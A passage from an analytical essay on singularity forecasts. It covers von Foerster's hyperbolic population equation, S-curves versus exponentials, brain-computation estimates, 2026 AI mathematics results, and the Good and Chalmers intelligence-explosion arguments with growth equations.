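| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
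| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For three decades, the world's population was larger than the equation predicted. Letters to *Science* had called the paper "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", as SciTechDaily recounts in *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), but the three who wrote it defended it, and textbooks in genetics, ecology and demography kept citing the equation into the 1980s. Umpleby's 1987 follow-up in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The economist Javier Birchenall, whose October 2026 essay in *Science* looks back at the episode, found that the hyperbolic equation was consistently more accurate than professional demographers' projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s, according to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would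 Reach Infinity* (2026).

The population fell below the curve in the early 1990s. SciTechDaily puts this around 1993, while Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found the population still above the curve at the halfway point in 1994. The difference is small enough that revisions in the data could explain it.

But the forecast had gone wrong much earlier. On the curve, the annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it should have climbed from about 1.5% in 1960 to 1.9% in 1975 and 3.7% in 2000. The real rate peaked in the early 1960s, as the population scientist Joel Cohen points out in DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). That was within a few years of the paper, and at just over 2% the rate was higher than the curve's, so the population moved ahead of the forecast. By the mid-1970s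 the rate had dropped below the curve's, and it kept dropping, but the population stayed ahead until about 1993. For nearly twenty years, anyone who checked only the total population would have thought the forecast was doing well, although the growth rate already showed that it had failed.

The fall came from lower birth rates. Von Foerster and his colleagues had written that to hold the population steady, people would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, and it is now slightly below half. In the early 1960s women had about five children on average. They now have 2.2, and the UN expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, as Kurier reports in *Weltbevölkerung* (2026). Kremer's first link may still hold, since more people probably do produce more ideas. His second link, from better technology to a larger population, broke because people chose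 to have fewer children once they were richer and more of their children survived.

Von Foerster may not have meant the date seriously. The complex-systems researcher Rocha, who discussed von Foerster's paper with him, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that it was tongue-in-cheek. In Rocha's account, von Foerster wanted people to limit population growth before finite resources did, and his larger point was that past data mislead about any system that can regulate itself. The closing pages of von Foerster's paper support this reading, since they call for a control on births, a "peoplo-stat". But the curve is the same whether or not the forecast assumes that people fail to act, and textbook writers generally left out that condition.

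### How many other curves fit

The good fit made the date look more certain than it was. *End of the world in 2026?* offers an app that lets readers move the doomsday date and refit the curve. The fit is still reasonable with a date around 2100 and *k* = 1.17. If someone had chosen those values in 1960, the predicted date would still be in the future in December 2026. *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* adds a limit to the equation, named after the Belgian mathematician who introduced the S-curve, and also gets a reasonable fit.

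In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Yakovenko (2025) repeated the analysis with data from 10,000 BC to 2023, plotting one divided by the population. If growth is hyperbolic, this quantity falls in a straight line and reaches zero on the date of the singularity. The plot is straight from about 1800 to 2000, and extending that line gives a singularity in 2030. After 2000 the data bend upwards, away from zero, which means growth has been slower than hyperbolic.

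He also found that the hyperbola does not fit all of history, contrary to what von Foerster's group had assumed. Population before 1700 fits a much slower curve, which is nearly exponential at first, then gradually speeds up, and would become infinite in 3130. Around 1700, the number of people added each year rose to roughly four times what that curve gives, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

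An observer in 1700 could therefore have had a curve that fitted more than eleven thousand years of data but predicted only about 0.8 billion people today, a tenth of the real number. Birchenall gives an example of an overestimate, in which someone in 200 BC who extrapolated the Stone Age trend would have expected the population to reach today's level by the year 1000.

Even a curve that includes the slowdown in population growth does not determine when the population will peak or at what size. Yakovenko replaces the infinite value with a peak of 8.23 billion people, also in 2030. The UN's estimate for 2026 is already higher, though he fitted his curve to World Bank figures, which run slightly lower. The UN projects a peak more than fifty years later and two billion people higher than his.

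### An early S-curve looks like an exponential

Population data are noisy, but better data would not remove the problem. A quantity that starts at 1 and at first doubles about every two years, like the number of transistors on a chip, could be growing exponentially or following an S-curve with the same starting rate and a ceiling of a million.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve | S-curve falls short by |
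|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 32 | 0.003% |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 0.1% |
| 30 | 32,768 | 31,728 | 3% |
| 34 | 131,072 | 115,883 | 12% |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | 511,856 | 51% |
| 50 | 33,554,432 | 971,060 | 97% |

After 30 years and fifteen doublings, the two curves differ by 3%. If measurements scatter by 7%, as the population estimates did, the difference stays within the noise until about year 32. By about year 40, the quantity has reached half its ceiling and growth is about to fall sharply.

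The shortfall at any moment is almost exactly the fraction of the ceiling that the quantity has reached. At 1% of the ceiling, the curve is 1% below the exponential. So an observer whose measurements are good to 7%, and who sees no slowdown, can conclude that the ceiling is at least about fourteen times the present level. Any ceiling beyond that, whether a hundred times higher or a billion, gives the same data. (A real observer would do worse, because the starting growth rate is also unknown and a slightly lower one hides part of the shortfall.)

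Processor speeds grew exponentially for 33 years, then slowed sharply. Intel's 1971 chip ran at 740,000 cycles a second, and by 2004 its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 billion, or 3.8 gigahertz, a doubling about every 2.7 years. On that trend, a 2024 chip would have run at nearly 700 gigahertz, but the fastest desktop processors on sale that year reached about 6. Engineers had kept heat under control by lowering the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, until the transistors leaked so much current that the voltage could not go much lower. No one could have predicted the slowdown from the pre-2004 speeds alone, though engineers who understood the leakage could see it coming.

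It is equally hard to tell an exponential from a curve that accelerates. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, work out how many improvements an ideal observer must see before deciding whether they arrive at a constant rate or a rising one. If each improvement raises the rate of arrival by *ℓ* (0.01 for 1%), the number needed is about

(12*z*²)^(1/3) × *ℓ*^(−2/3)

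where *z* depends on how often the observer is willing to be wrong and is 1.645 for 5%. When each improvement speeds things up by 10%, about 15 improvements are enough. At 1%, it takes about 70. And this observer has advantages that no real one has, since they see every improvement as it happens and know both the starting rate and the size of the acceleration to look for.

### Three critics

The physicist Theodore Modis has made the S-curve objection to forecasters of a singularity. In 2002 he collected thirteen lists of the great turning points since the Big Bang, such as the origin of life and the invention of writing, and measured how the gaps between them shrank. He fitted both an exponential and an S-curve and kept the S-curve, on which the pace of change had already peaked and would decline. His forecast is no more reliable than Kurzweil's, because it also extends a fitted curve, and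 the lists are doubtful data. People choosing turning points remember more recent ones than ancient ones, which would produce shrinking gaps even if the pace had never changed. Modis did establish that the same kind of evidence leads to opposite conclusions depending on which curve the analyst prefers.

Kurzweil's argument needs to rule out that the chain of S-curves will end, as it did for aircraft speed. The official air speed record was 41 kilometres an hour in 1906. Better propeller aircraft and then jets raised it to 3,530 by 1976, doubling it about every eleven years. At that rate, the record would reach about 85,000 kilometres an hour in 2026, three times the speed of a satellite in low orbit. Instead, the 1976 record for jet aircraft still stands. Designers knew how to go faster, but heat and cost rose steeply and few customers had a reason to pay. Kurzweil's data on five kinds of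 computing machinery span many years, but they contain only four transitions from one technology to the next, and such transitions have not always happened in other fields.

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) disputes that technology has accelerated. He was born in 1956 and compares his life with that of his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw electric light, telephones, cars, aircraft, nuclear power, antibiotics and most vaccines arrive, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80% during those years. In his own lifetime he saw computers, the contraceptive pill and a few trips to the Moon that led to little. He thinks the famous chart of productivity, flat until about 1750 and then almost vertical, shows the spread of an economic system based on growth, which he distinguishes from technical progress.

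The comparison is a useful check on charts that show only computing, but it depends on which inventions one lists and how important one thinks they are. Nordmann also overstates his case when he writes that deaths from cancer and stroke continue "practically unabated". When he wrote, age-adjusted death rates from stroke had been falling in rich countries for decades, and age-adjusted death rates from cancer had been falling in many of them for more than ten years.

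Nordmann's example of a bad extrapolation was the speed of brain-computer interfaces. In 2002 people could use one to send a computer 2 bits a minute, and in 2006 they could send 40, or five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that by 2020 such interfaces would be as fast as speech. Nordmann replied that the method required such intense concentration that it could never reach that speed without far better knowledge of how thoughts correspond to processes in the brain. In 2023 a team at Stanford reported 62 words a minute from a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly, using electrodes implanted in her brain. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160. The extrapolation was wrong about 2020, but Nordmann had underestimated how soon a different method would overcome the limit he had identified.

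His stronger point is that Moore's law held so well partly because the semiconductor industry adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums on research to stay on schedule. It is therefore a poor model for trends that nobody is working to maintain. He objects in particular to applying it to medicine, where a chip that makes thousands of blood measurements does not help a doctor who cannot interpret them.

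The political scientists Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute is mainly about the philosophy of history, which would explain why evidence so seldom changes anyone's mind. They quote Vinge's 1983 remark that the exact process leading to the singularity could not yet be predicted but was "not important". Kurzweil goes further. He traces his law from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang through life and brains to technology, and calls the singularity humanity's destiny. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more careful, saying that present trends must continue and superintelligence must be technically feasible, and that both are likely but not certain.

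Their diagnosis fits the cosmic version of the argument very well but fits Moore's law badly. No observation of chips or brains could count against a law that describes the purpose of the universe. But whether engineers can make a transistor that uses half the energy in two years is a technical question, and people who disagree about it can check the result then.

### The case for extrapolating anyway

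Simple extrapolations have often been more accurate than experts who had good reasons to expect a trend to end. Moore based his first forecast on about six years of data, and the chip industry kept up some version of it for more than half a century, while engineers repeatedly said that physical limits were near. Von Foerster's "doomsday equation" for world population eventually failed, but for three decades it was more accurate than demographers' official projections, including those for 1985.

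Someone who refuses to extrapolate is usually still making a forecast, either that things will stay roughly as they are or that growth will soon slow to a comfortable rate. The demographers of the 1960s assumed something like that. An observer in 1700 who dismissed all talk of faster growth would have been relying on a pattern thousands of years old, just before it broke. A trend can break in either direction, so the possibility of a break does not show whether growth will speed up or slow down.

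Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, takes a more radical sceptical view. In a 2026 video, she argued that forecasts of AI smarter than humans by 2030 are baseless because they depend on machines that can build machines smarter than humans. She argued that nobody can say which operations such a machine would have to carry out, because anybody who knew would already have built it. She concluded that the idea is pure speculation and that there is no rational ground for concern.

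Her colleague at the institute, the mathematical statistician Häggström (2026), replied in November in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* that the argument applies equally to every future technology, because the only fact it uses about superhuman AI is that such AI does not yet exist. It would make forecasts of economic growth irrational, because economists expect most growth to come from technology that nobody has invented yet. It would also have justified the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who said on 11 September 1933 that anyone looking for a source of power in the atom was talking "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. On Hattiangadi's reasoning, Szilard and Einstein also had no rational basis for warning President Roosevelt in August 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible, because nobody had built one.

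Häggström is right that the argument fails in this general form. Not knowing how to build something makes it hard to predict when it will arrive, but doesn't make an early arrival improbable. Häggström accepts a milder lesson from the writer Nassim Taleb, that anyone who could fully foresee the wheel would already be on the way to having one. His reply gives no positive reason to expect superhuman AI soon, and he doesn't claim that it does. On that question, he refers readers to technical work on whether AI research can speed itself up.

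His nuclear example also shows how a discovery can turn a poor forecast into a good one. In 1933 physicists had measured the energy in the nucleus and Szilard had a mechanism for releasing it, but he knew of no element in which the reaction would work. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that uranium splits, and within months physicists saw that it could sustain a chain reaction. These findings made the warning of 1939 much better founded than any Szilard could have written in 1933, although no trend in energy production had changed.

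### When a trend counts as evidence

The examples suggest that a trend is good evidence about the future when the forecaster knows what causes it and can check that the cause is still operating. Von Foerster proposed that larger populations cooperate better and so grow faster. This was specific enough to test, and by the mid-1970s the growth rate no longer fit it. Kremer's version is better still because it separates invention from births, which makes it possible to see which of the two changed. Kurzweil's cosmic curve has no mechanism connecting the formation of atoms to the price of microchips, so the thirteen billion years of data before microchips don't make forecasts about them more reliable.

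On this view, Nordmann's complaint about the road map partly counts in favour of Moore's law, because company spending on shrinking transistors is a cause that outsiders can observe. They can see whether the spending continues and whether each round is still profitable. The research needed for each doubling has risen steeply.

The forecaster also needs to find the limit from a source other than the curve. As the table of the exponential and the S-curve shows, a ceiling becomes visible in growth data only when it is close. Physics and engineering can be used to find it much earlier. Conventional circuits could become somewhat more than 10,000 times as efficient as those of 2026, which is about thirteen doublings. At one doubling every two years, that would take some 27 years, until the early 2050s. Physics therefore does not rule out Moore-like progress until Kurzweil's date of 2045, though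 it does rule out several more decades beyond that for this kind of circuit. Growth from 2026 to 2045 at the same pace would multiply efficiency by about 700, well short of the billionfold increases in his forecasts. The rest would have to come from larger machines, better programs or a new kind of hardware, and the trend in transistors can't be used to predict whether those will arrive.

Sixty years of data support a ten-year forecast better than a hundred-year one, as long as the growth over those sixty years came from one cause. The chart must also show the quantity that matters. Transistor counts kept rising after 2004 while the speed of each processor stalled, so a forecast of how fast programs would run depended on which of the two the forecaster had plotted.

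Hyperbolic growth has come back, as Li and colleagues put it, as a hypothesis about software. In the models they study, recursive self-improvement makes growth feed on itself, as population growth once did. This argument is better than Adams's or Kurzweil's because it has an explicit mechanism. It also avoids the link between output and population growth that broke in the 20th century, because the number of copies of a program need not fall as the program improves. But growth accelerates only if each improvement makes the next one sufficiently easier to find, and charts of past population, output or transistor counts do not measure that.

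## Does more computing power bring more intelligence?

More computing power has so far brought more capable AI, but the gain from each extra unit of computing varies enormously between tasks. Kurzweil ignores this variation when he forecasts a machine a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence, because he measures intelligence in operations per second. Someone can accept the data on computing growth and still doubt that measure.

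### How much computing does a brain do?

Forecasters usually link computing power to intelligence through the human brain. They reason that a machine that performs as many operations per second as a brain should have enough hardware to do what a person does. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at every connection, which gave 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2023. NVIDIA's Rubin chip of 2026 comes close to that speed but costs tens of thousands of dollars.

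The calculation depends heavily on how often a connection is active. *More than MACs* (2025), a paper on hardware modelled on the brain, uses an average firing rate of 0.7 per second, almost 300 times lower than Kurzweil's 200. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections, this gives 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book on the singularity, Kurzweil estimated that a more detailed simulation, one that includes the irregular behaviour of every neuron and connection, would take about 10¹⁹ operations per second.

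Neurons don't do arithmetic, so estimates of the brain's computing power depend on what we count as an operation. We could count one each time a connection fires, but *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that the exact timing of a signal and the chemicals around the cell can also matter. Nobody knows how much of this detail an emulation of a brain would have to include. For that reason, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) repeats a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second.

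A machine that only has to perform tasks as well as a brain could leave out most of the biology. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways to estimate the computing power needed. He gave most weight to estimates of the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms well enough to reproduce its performance, which suggested 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Another method starts from a part of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up. A third starts from the brain's power use of about 20 watts, which at body temperature would allow at most about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second under the Landauer limit. The last, which he discussed only briefly, uses the amount of communication between neurons.

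Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%. He warned that these are rough calculations and that the experts he found may lean towards low figures.

The table shows how many brains the Colossus 2 data centre, at about 2 × 10²¹ operations per second, would match under each estimate. The estimates count different kinds of operation, so the comparison is very rough.

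| Estimate | Operations per second | Brains matched by Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *More than MACs*, low end | 7 × 10¹³ | 30 million |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 2 million |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 100,000 |
| Kurzweil, with detailed neurons | 10¹⁹ | 200 |
| Carlsmith, less than 10% chance of needing more | 10²¹ | 2 |
| *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, high end | 10³⁰ | One 500-millionth |

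By Carlsmith's central estimate, one NVIDIA H100, a chip on sale since 2022, is as fast as a brain. No program from 2022 could make an H100 do everything a person can do, and the same chip now runs much better programs. So matching the brain's speed shows at most that a machine can perform enough operations per second. It would still need enough memory, fast enough connections and the right software. Kurzweil agreed that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient". *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which puts the brain at 10¹⁶ operations per second, likewise uses "brain-equivalent" as a unit of reference, without claiming that this much computing would reproduce a mind.

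A machine fast enough to run an intelligent program may be far too slow to produce one. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. People learn from much less data. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker noted in 2022 that GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, had trained on about half a trillion words, or some 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children become fairly good at language in three years. Because training takes so much more computing than running, an organisation with enough computing to train a system can then run a great many copies of it.

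### Thirty-three million times the hardware

The philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the history of computing shows large increases in hardware bringing much smaller increases in intelligence. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. He expects many readers to find that implausible. Anyone who accepts it, he says, has to explain what kind of intelligence has grown that much and why more of it would make a machine proportionally better at designing other machines.

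For evidence he uses a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In all five, people applied exponentially more computing over the years, and performance improved only linearly. If intelligence behaves the same way, it could grow exponentially only if computing grew faster than exponentially. (Thorstad also doubts that research can sustain such growth, which is a separate objection.)

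Doubling a chess program's speed adds a roughly fixed number of points to its Elo rating, which expresses its odds of winning. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Programmers have often found that each doubling adds about 60 points. At that rate, Thorstad's 33-million-fold increase, which is about 25 doublings, would add about 1,500 points.

A gain of 1,500 points is about the distance from an ordinary club player to the world champion, though it sounds small beside 33 million. Chess programs gained even more, because their methods improved as well as the machines. In the early 1970s a decent club player could beat the best programs. They passed the best humans around the turn of the century and kept improving. The strongest now have ratings above 3,500 on computer lists, while the highest human rating ever is 2,882, though the two scales are not strictly comparable.

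Thorstad's evidence therefore counts strongly against inferring intelligence directly from hardware growth, as Kurzweil's 2045 forecast does. It counts much less against the expectation that machines will far surpass people, because a steady linear gain can do that too. For a singularity-scale machine running on the electricity of Colossus 2, physics allows at most six orders of magnitude more computing power with the usual kind of circuit. That is 20 doublings, or 1,200 chess rating points at the old rate. The real gain in chess would be smaller, because no program can do better than perfect play, and the strongest programs already draw most of their games against each other.

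### Linear on one scale, exponential on another

Whether chess progress counts as slow also depends on the scale. Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which a player twice as strong as another has two-to-one odds of beating them. On this scale, a gain of 60 points multiplies a program's strength by 1.41, and 25 such gains multiply it by about 5,600. The programs' linear gains in rating were therefore exponential gains in strength.

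Ord doubts that anyone can say which scale is the natural one for intelligence, or even that there is a right answer. This weakens Thorstad's argument, because whether gains are linear depends on the rating system as much as on the programs. It equally weakens the argument that progress is explosive, because the same data can show AI ability rising exponentially on one scale and in a straight line on another.

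Changing the scale in this way cannot create or remove a finite-time singularity. If a quantity grows without limit by some date, its logarithm does too. With other pairs of measures, one can become infinite while the other barely changes. For example, engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures. A system that does one-hour tasks and gets 90% of them right works for about ten hours between mistakes. At 99% it works for 100 hours, and at 99.9% for 1,000. If it gets every task right, the time between failures is infinite, but the success rate has only risen from 99.9% to 100%.

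Ord borrows a distinction from physics to describe this. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild's equations for a black hole gave an infinite value at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that this came from the coordinates he had used. No change of coordinates removes the infinite value at the centre of the hole. An infinite time between failures is like the infinite value at the event horizon, because it comes from the way the quantity is expressed.

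He applies the point to the most widely used measure of general AI ability, the time horizon published by the evaluation group METR. This is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given chance of success, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Time horizons have grown exponentially in recent years, and possibly faster. This partly answers Thorstad, who wrote in 2024 that nobody had supplied a plausible measure of performance that showed consistent exponential growth.

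But an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system never failed at the kinds of task in the test, which are routine professional jobs on a computer. Such a system might still be unable to learn continually or from a few examples, and it might lack creativity. Other systems could be much better at the same kind of work, solving harder problems with less computing. The longest tasks in the current test also take a human only 16 hours, and METR says the test can't be used to estimate longer horizons.

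Ord thinks an AI system with unlimited computing power would solve many problems, but he doubts that present methods would make it excel at all of them. Much recent progress has come from training systems on tasks where a program can check the answer. Where no such check exists, he thinks performance might level off no matter how much computing power is available.

### Pinker and Alexander

Pinker's more basic objection is that intelligence is not a single quantity that computing can increase. He defines it as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy can be smart for a team trying to win but stupid for one trying to lose, or smart under professional rules but stupid under college rules. He argued in 2022 that there are therefore as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that engineers will produce "just better and better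 gadgets".

Psychologists measure a general factor in human intelligence, known as *g*, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In a reply that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published in July 2022 in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker accepts that *g* is useful for comparing people but thinks it is irrelevant to AI. He compares it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines tend to have better sound systems, but he argues that the rating doesn't explain how engines work and that extrapolating it to a "supervehicle" is fantasy. He adds that, by some parts of an IQ test, superintelligence arrived in the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person.

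The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander disputed Pinker's position in a 2026 open letter. He thinks it is common sense that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his argument needs nothing more philosophical than that. He compares Pinker's position to a 2017 joke paper that "proved" machines can never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions. Some comparisons are unclear, since a snake is longer than a person but only a few inches tall, but a cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person.

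Alexander also cites Pinker's record of predicting AI progress. In 2022, GPT-3 could not reliably say how many trophies were on a table after someone put two there and added another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes. Pinker doubted it, though he admitted at the time that GPT-3 had refuted his intuitions about what such a network could do. GPT-4 got such questions right, and later models solved much harder ones.

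Alexander grants that progress will level off eventually, but he sees no good argument that it will do so at any particular point, such as just below human ability. Aaronson argues that it would be a coincidence if evolution had stopped near the best that physics allows, because the width of the birth canal, the need to move around and a limited energy supply all restricted the size of the brain, and natural selection never favoured skill at algebraic number theory.

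This part of Alexander's case is strong, but his evidence for a single underlying quantity is weaker. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto which found that one factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on any benchmark, or standard test. But successive models have generally had more parameters, more data and more computing, so their scores on different tests would rise together even if the tests measured separate abilities. The factor helps predict how the next model of the same kind will score, but it doesn't show that an ability nobody has yet trained or tested will improve with the rest.

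Pinker also argues that any intelligent system is limited by the need to learn about the world through observation and experiment. This limit matters more in some fields than in others. Nobody can work out the side effects of a new drug by thought alone, although a cleverer researcher might need fewer trials to find them. Pure mathematics needs no observations, and a computer can check a finished proof, so if more computing power increases ability in any field, it should do so in mathematics.

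### What computation bought in 2025 and 2026

The Olympiad gold medal of July 2025 was for problems set for school students. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed. The computer-checked proof shows that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, equivalent to one agent working nonstop for about a century.

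Other results took far less computing. In October, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, with an average budget of three hours of computing per question at the level of its "Pro" service (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #189*, 2026). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, while working with the company's model Claude (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, 2026).

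A simplified calculation shows why mathematics rewards computing so well. Suppose one attempt at a proof succeeds only once in 10,000 tries. If 10,000 agents each try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, and with 50,000 agents it is over 99%. A proof checker then picks out the correct attempt at little cost. Without one, somebody would have to find a single right answer among thousands of wrong ones. (Real agents divide up the work and share results, so they should do better than this.)

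The same calculation reproduces Thorstad's pattern. If each small increase in difficulty cuts the chance of success per attempt to a tenth of what it was, success takes ten times as many attempts, so solving steadily harder problems takes exponentially more computing. A better model can raise the chance per attempt and make those extra attempts unnecessary. If a model could never produce the necessary idea, running more copies of it won't help.

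The role of computing alone in the Navier–Stokes result is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents started from a promising approach they had not found themselves. On 20 November he and Alpöge released a proof that needs no outside force, relying heavily on AI, according to Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). So two mathematicians working with AI found a stronger result within three months.

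Systems that can do this still fail at things most people find easy. Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) collected 544 such questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, starting from questions that at least one AI model had got wrong. The five best of the 18 models they tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when a question counted as solved only if the model got it right on repeated tries and on close variants.

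Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. Reasoning for longer means using more operations on the same question, so this directly tests whether more computation brings more ability. A model that misreads a picture probably then reasons carefully about the wrong scene. If it misreads the picture in the same way each time, running it 10,000 times will not help, and there is no equivalent of a proof checker to catch the mistake.

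## Could a machine that designs its successors set off runaway growth?

It could, if each round of improvement adds to research ability faster than the next improvement gets harder to find. Runaway growth depends on how much better each successor is and how long it takes to build, and we can't infer either from the fact that a machine can build a better one.

### Good's argument and its weak step

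Good had the idea several years before his well-known article. In a 1959 report, quoted in Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, he imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was good enough to work on designing a better one. He thought an "explosion" would clearly follow, and that people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. His later argument comes down to two steps:

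1. An ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can.
2. Its successor can design a better machine again, and so on, and intelligence explodes.

Step 1 compares the machine with human designers, while step 2 needs it to outdo itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplies the connection. Humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a machine that can design something better than any human could design can also design something better than itself. His own version runs as follows:

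1. There will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.
4. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers allows centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the other two. He qualifies each with "absent defeaters", meaning that a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention could stop the process. He supports the second premise by noting that engineers can usually extend a method that works, for example by improving a learning algorithm or running it for longer.

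The explosion comes from the third premise. If the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some amount, and every machine can build a successor that exceeds it by at least as much, then enough rounds lead to AI++. This assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

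If every machine is 10% better than the last, 49 rounds give a hundredfold improvement. But a 10% gain might lead to only a 5% gain in the next round, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine in this endless series would still be better than the one that built it, as in Good's argument, but none would be more than 22% better than the first.

Chalmers raised this possibility himself but thought proportionate gains plausible. He wrote that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, so the example concerns design ability, not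 general intelligence.

In a later reply to his critics, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers wrote that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had focused on it. He also repeated a parody by a teacher in one of his audiences. Suppose a superteacher teaches better than any existing teacher. Because teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would expect this, because a teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and human brains can learn only so much. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone can't make an intelligence explosion likely.

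Pinker's objection that intelligence is not a single quantity weakens this argument less than it weakens Kurzweil's forecast, because the loop of machines designing better machines needs only design ability. Chalmers uses programming as his example. An explosion in programming ability would matter to most people only if other abilities, such as solving scientific problems, improved along with it, and he leaves open whether they would.

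### When growth becomes explosive

Economists put the size of the gains into an equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

Suppose the ability of AI systems, *A*, grows at the rate d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*, where *k* is a constant and *r* measures the returns to research. Each doubling of *A* then takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. Growth is explosive only if *r* exceeds 1. An *r* of 1 gives exponential growth, and an *r* of 2 gives hyperbolic growth. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last, so *A* keeps growing but at a falling percentage rate.

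An *r* only slightly above 1 would make little difference for a long time. If *A* is growing at a rate that would double it in a year, the equation gives an infinite value after about 1.4 years when *r* is 2, after 14 years when *r* is 1.1, and after 144 years when *r* is 1.01.

To find out what determines *r*, modellers usually start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology:

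d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ *A*^(1 − β)

*A* is now the level of technology, *L* the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, describes how well researchers work in parallel. Twice as many people usually make less than twice as much progress because some of them duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With the same researchers, each doubling of *A* divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β. Economists call this "fishing out", after a pond where the easy fish are caught first.

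With a fixed number of researchers and any β above zero, growth is slower than exponential. Jones attributed the steady growth of technology to the growing number of people who work on it.

AI could supply that growing workforce itself. If *A* stands for the efficiency of the software and *C* for computing power, the amount of AI labour is *L* = *CA*. As Ord shows, substituting this into Jones's equation gives

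d*A*/d*t* = δ*C*^λ *A*^λ *A*^(1 − β) = δ*C*^λ *A*^(1 + λ − β)

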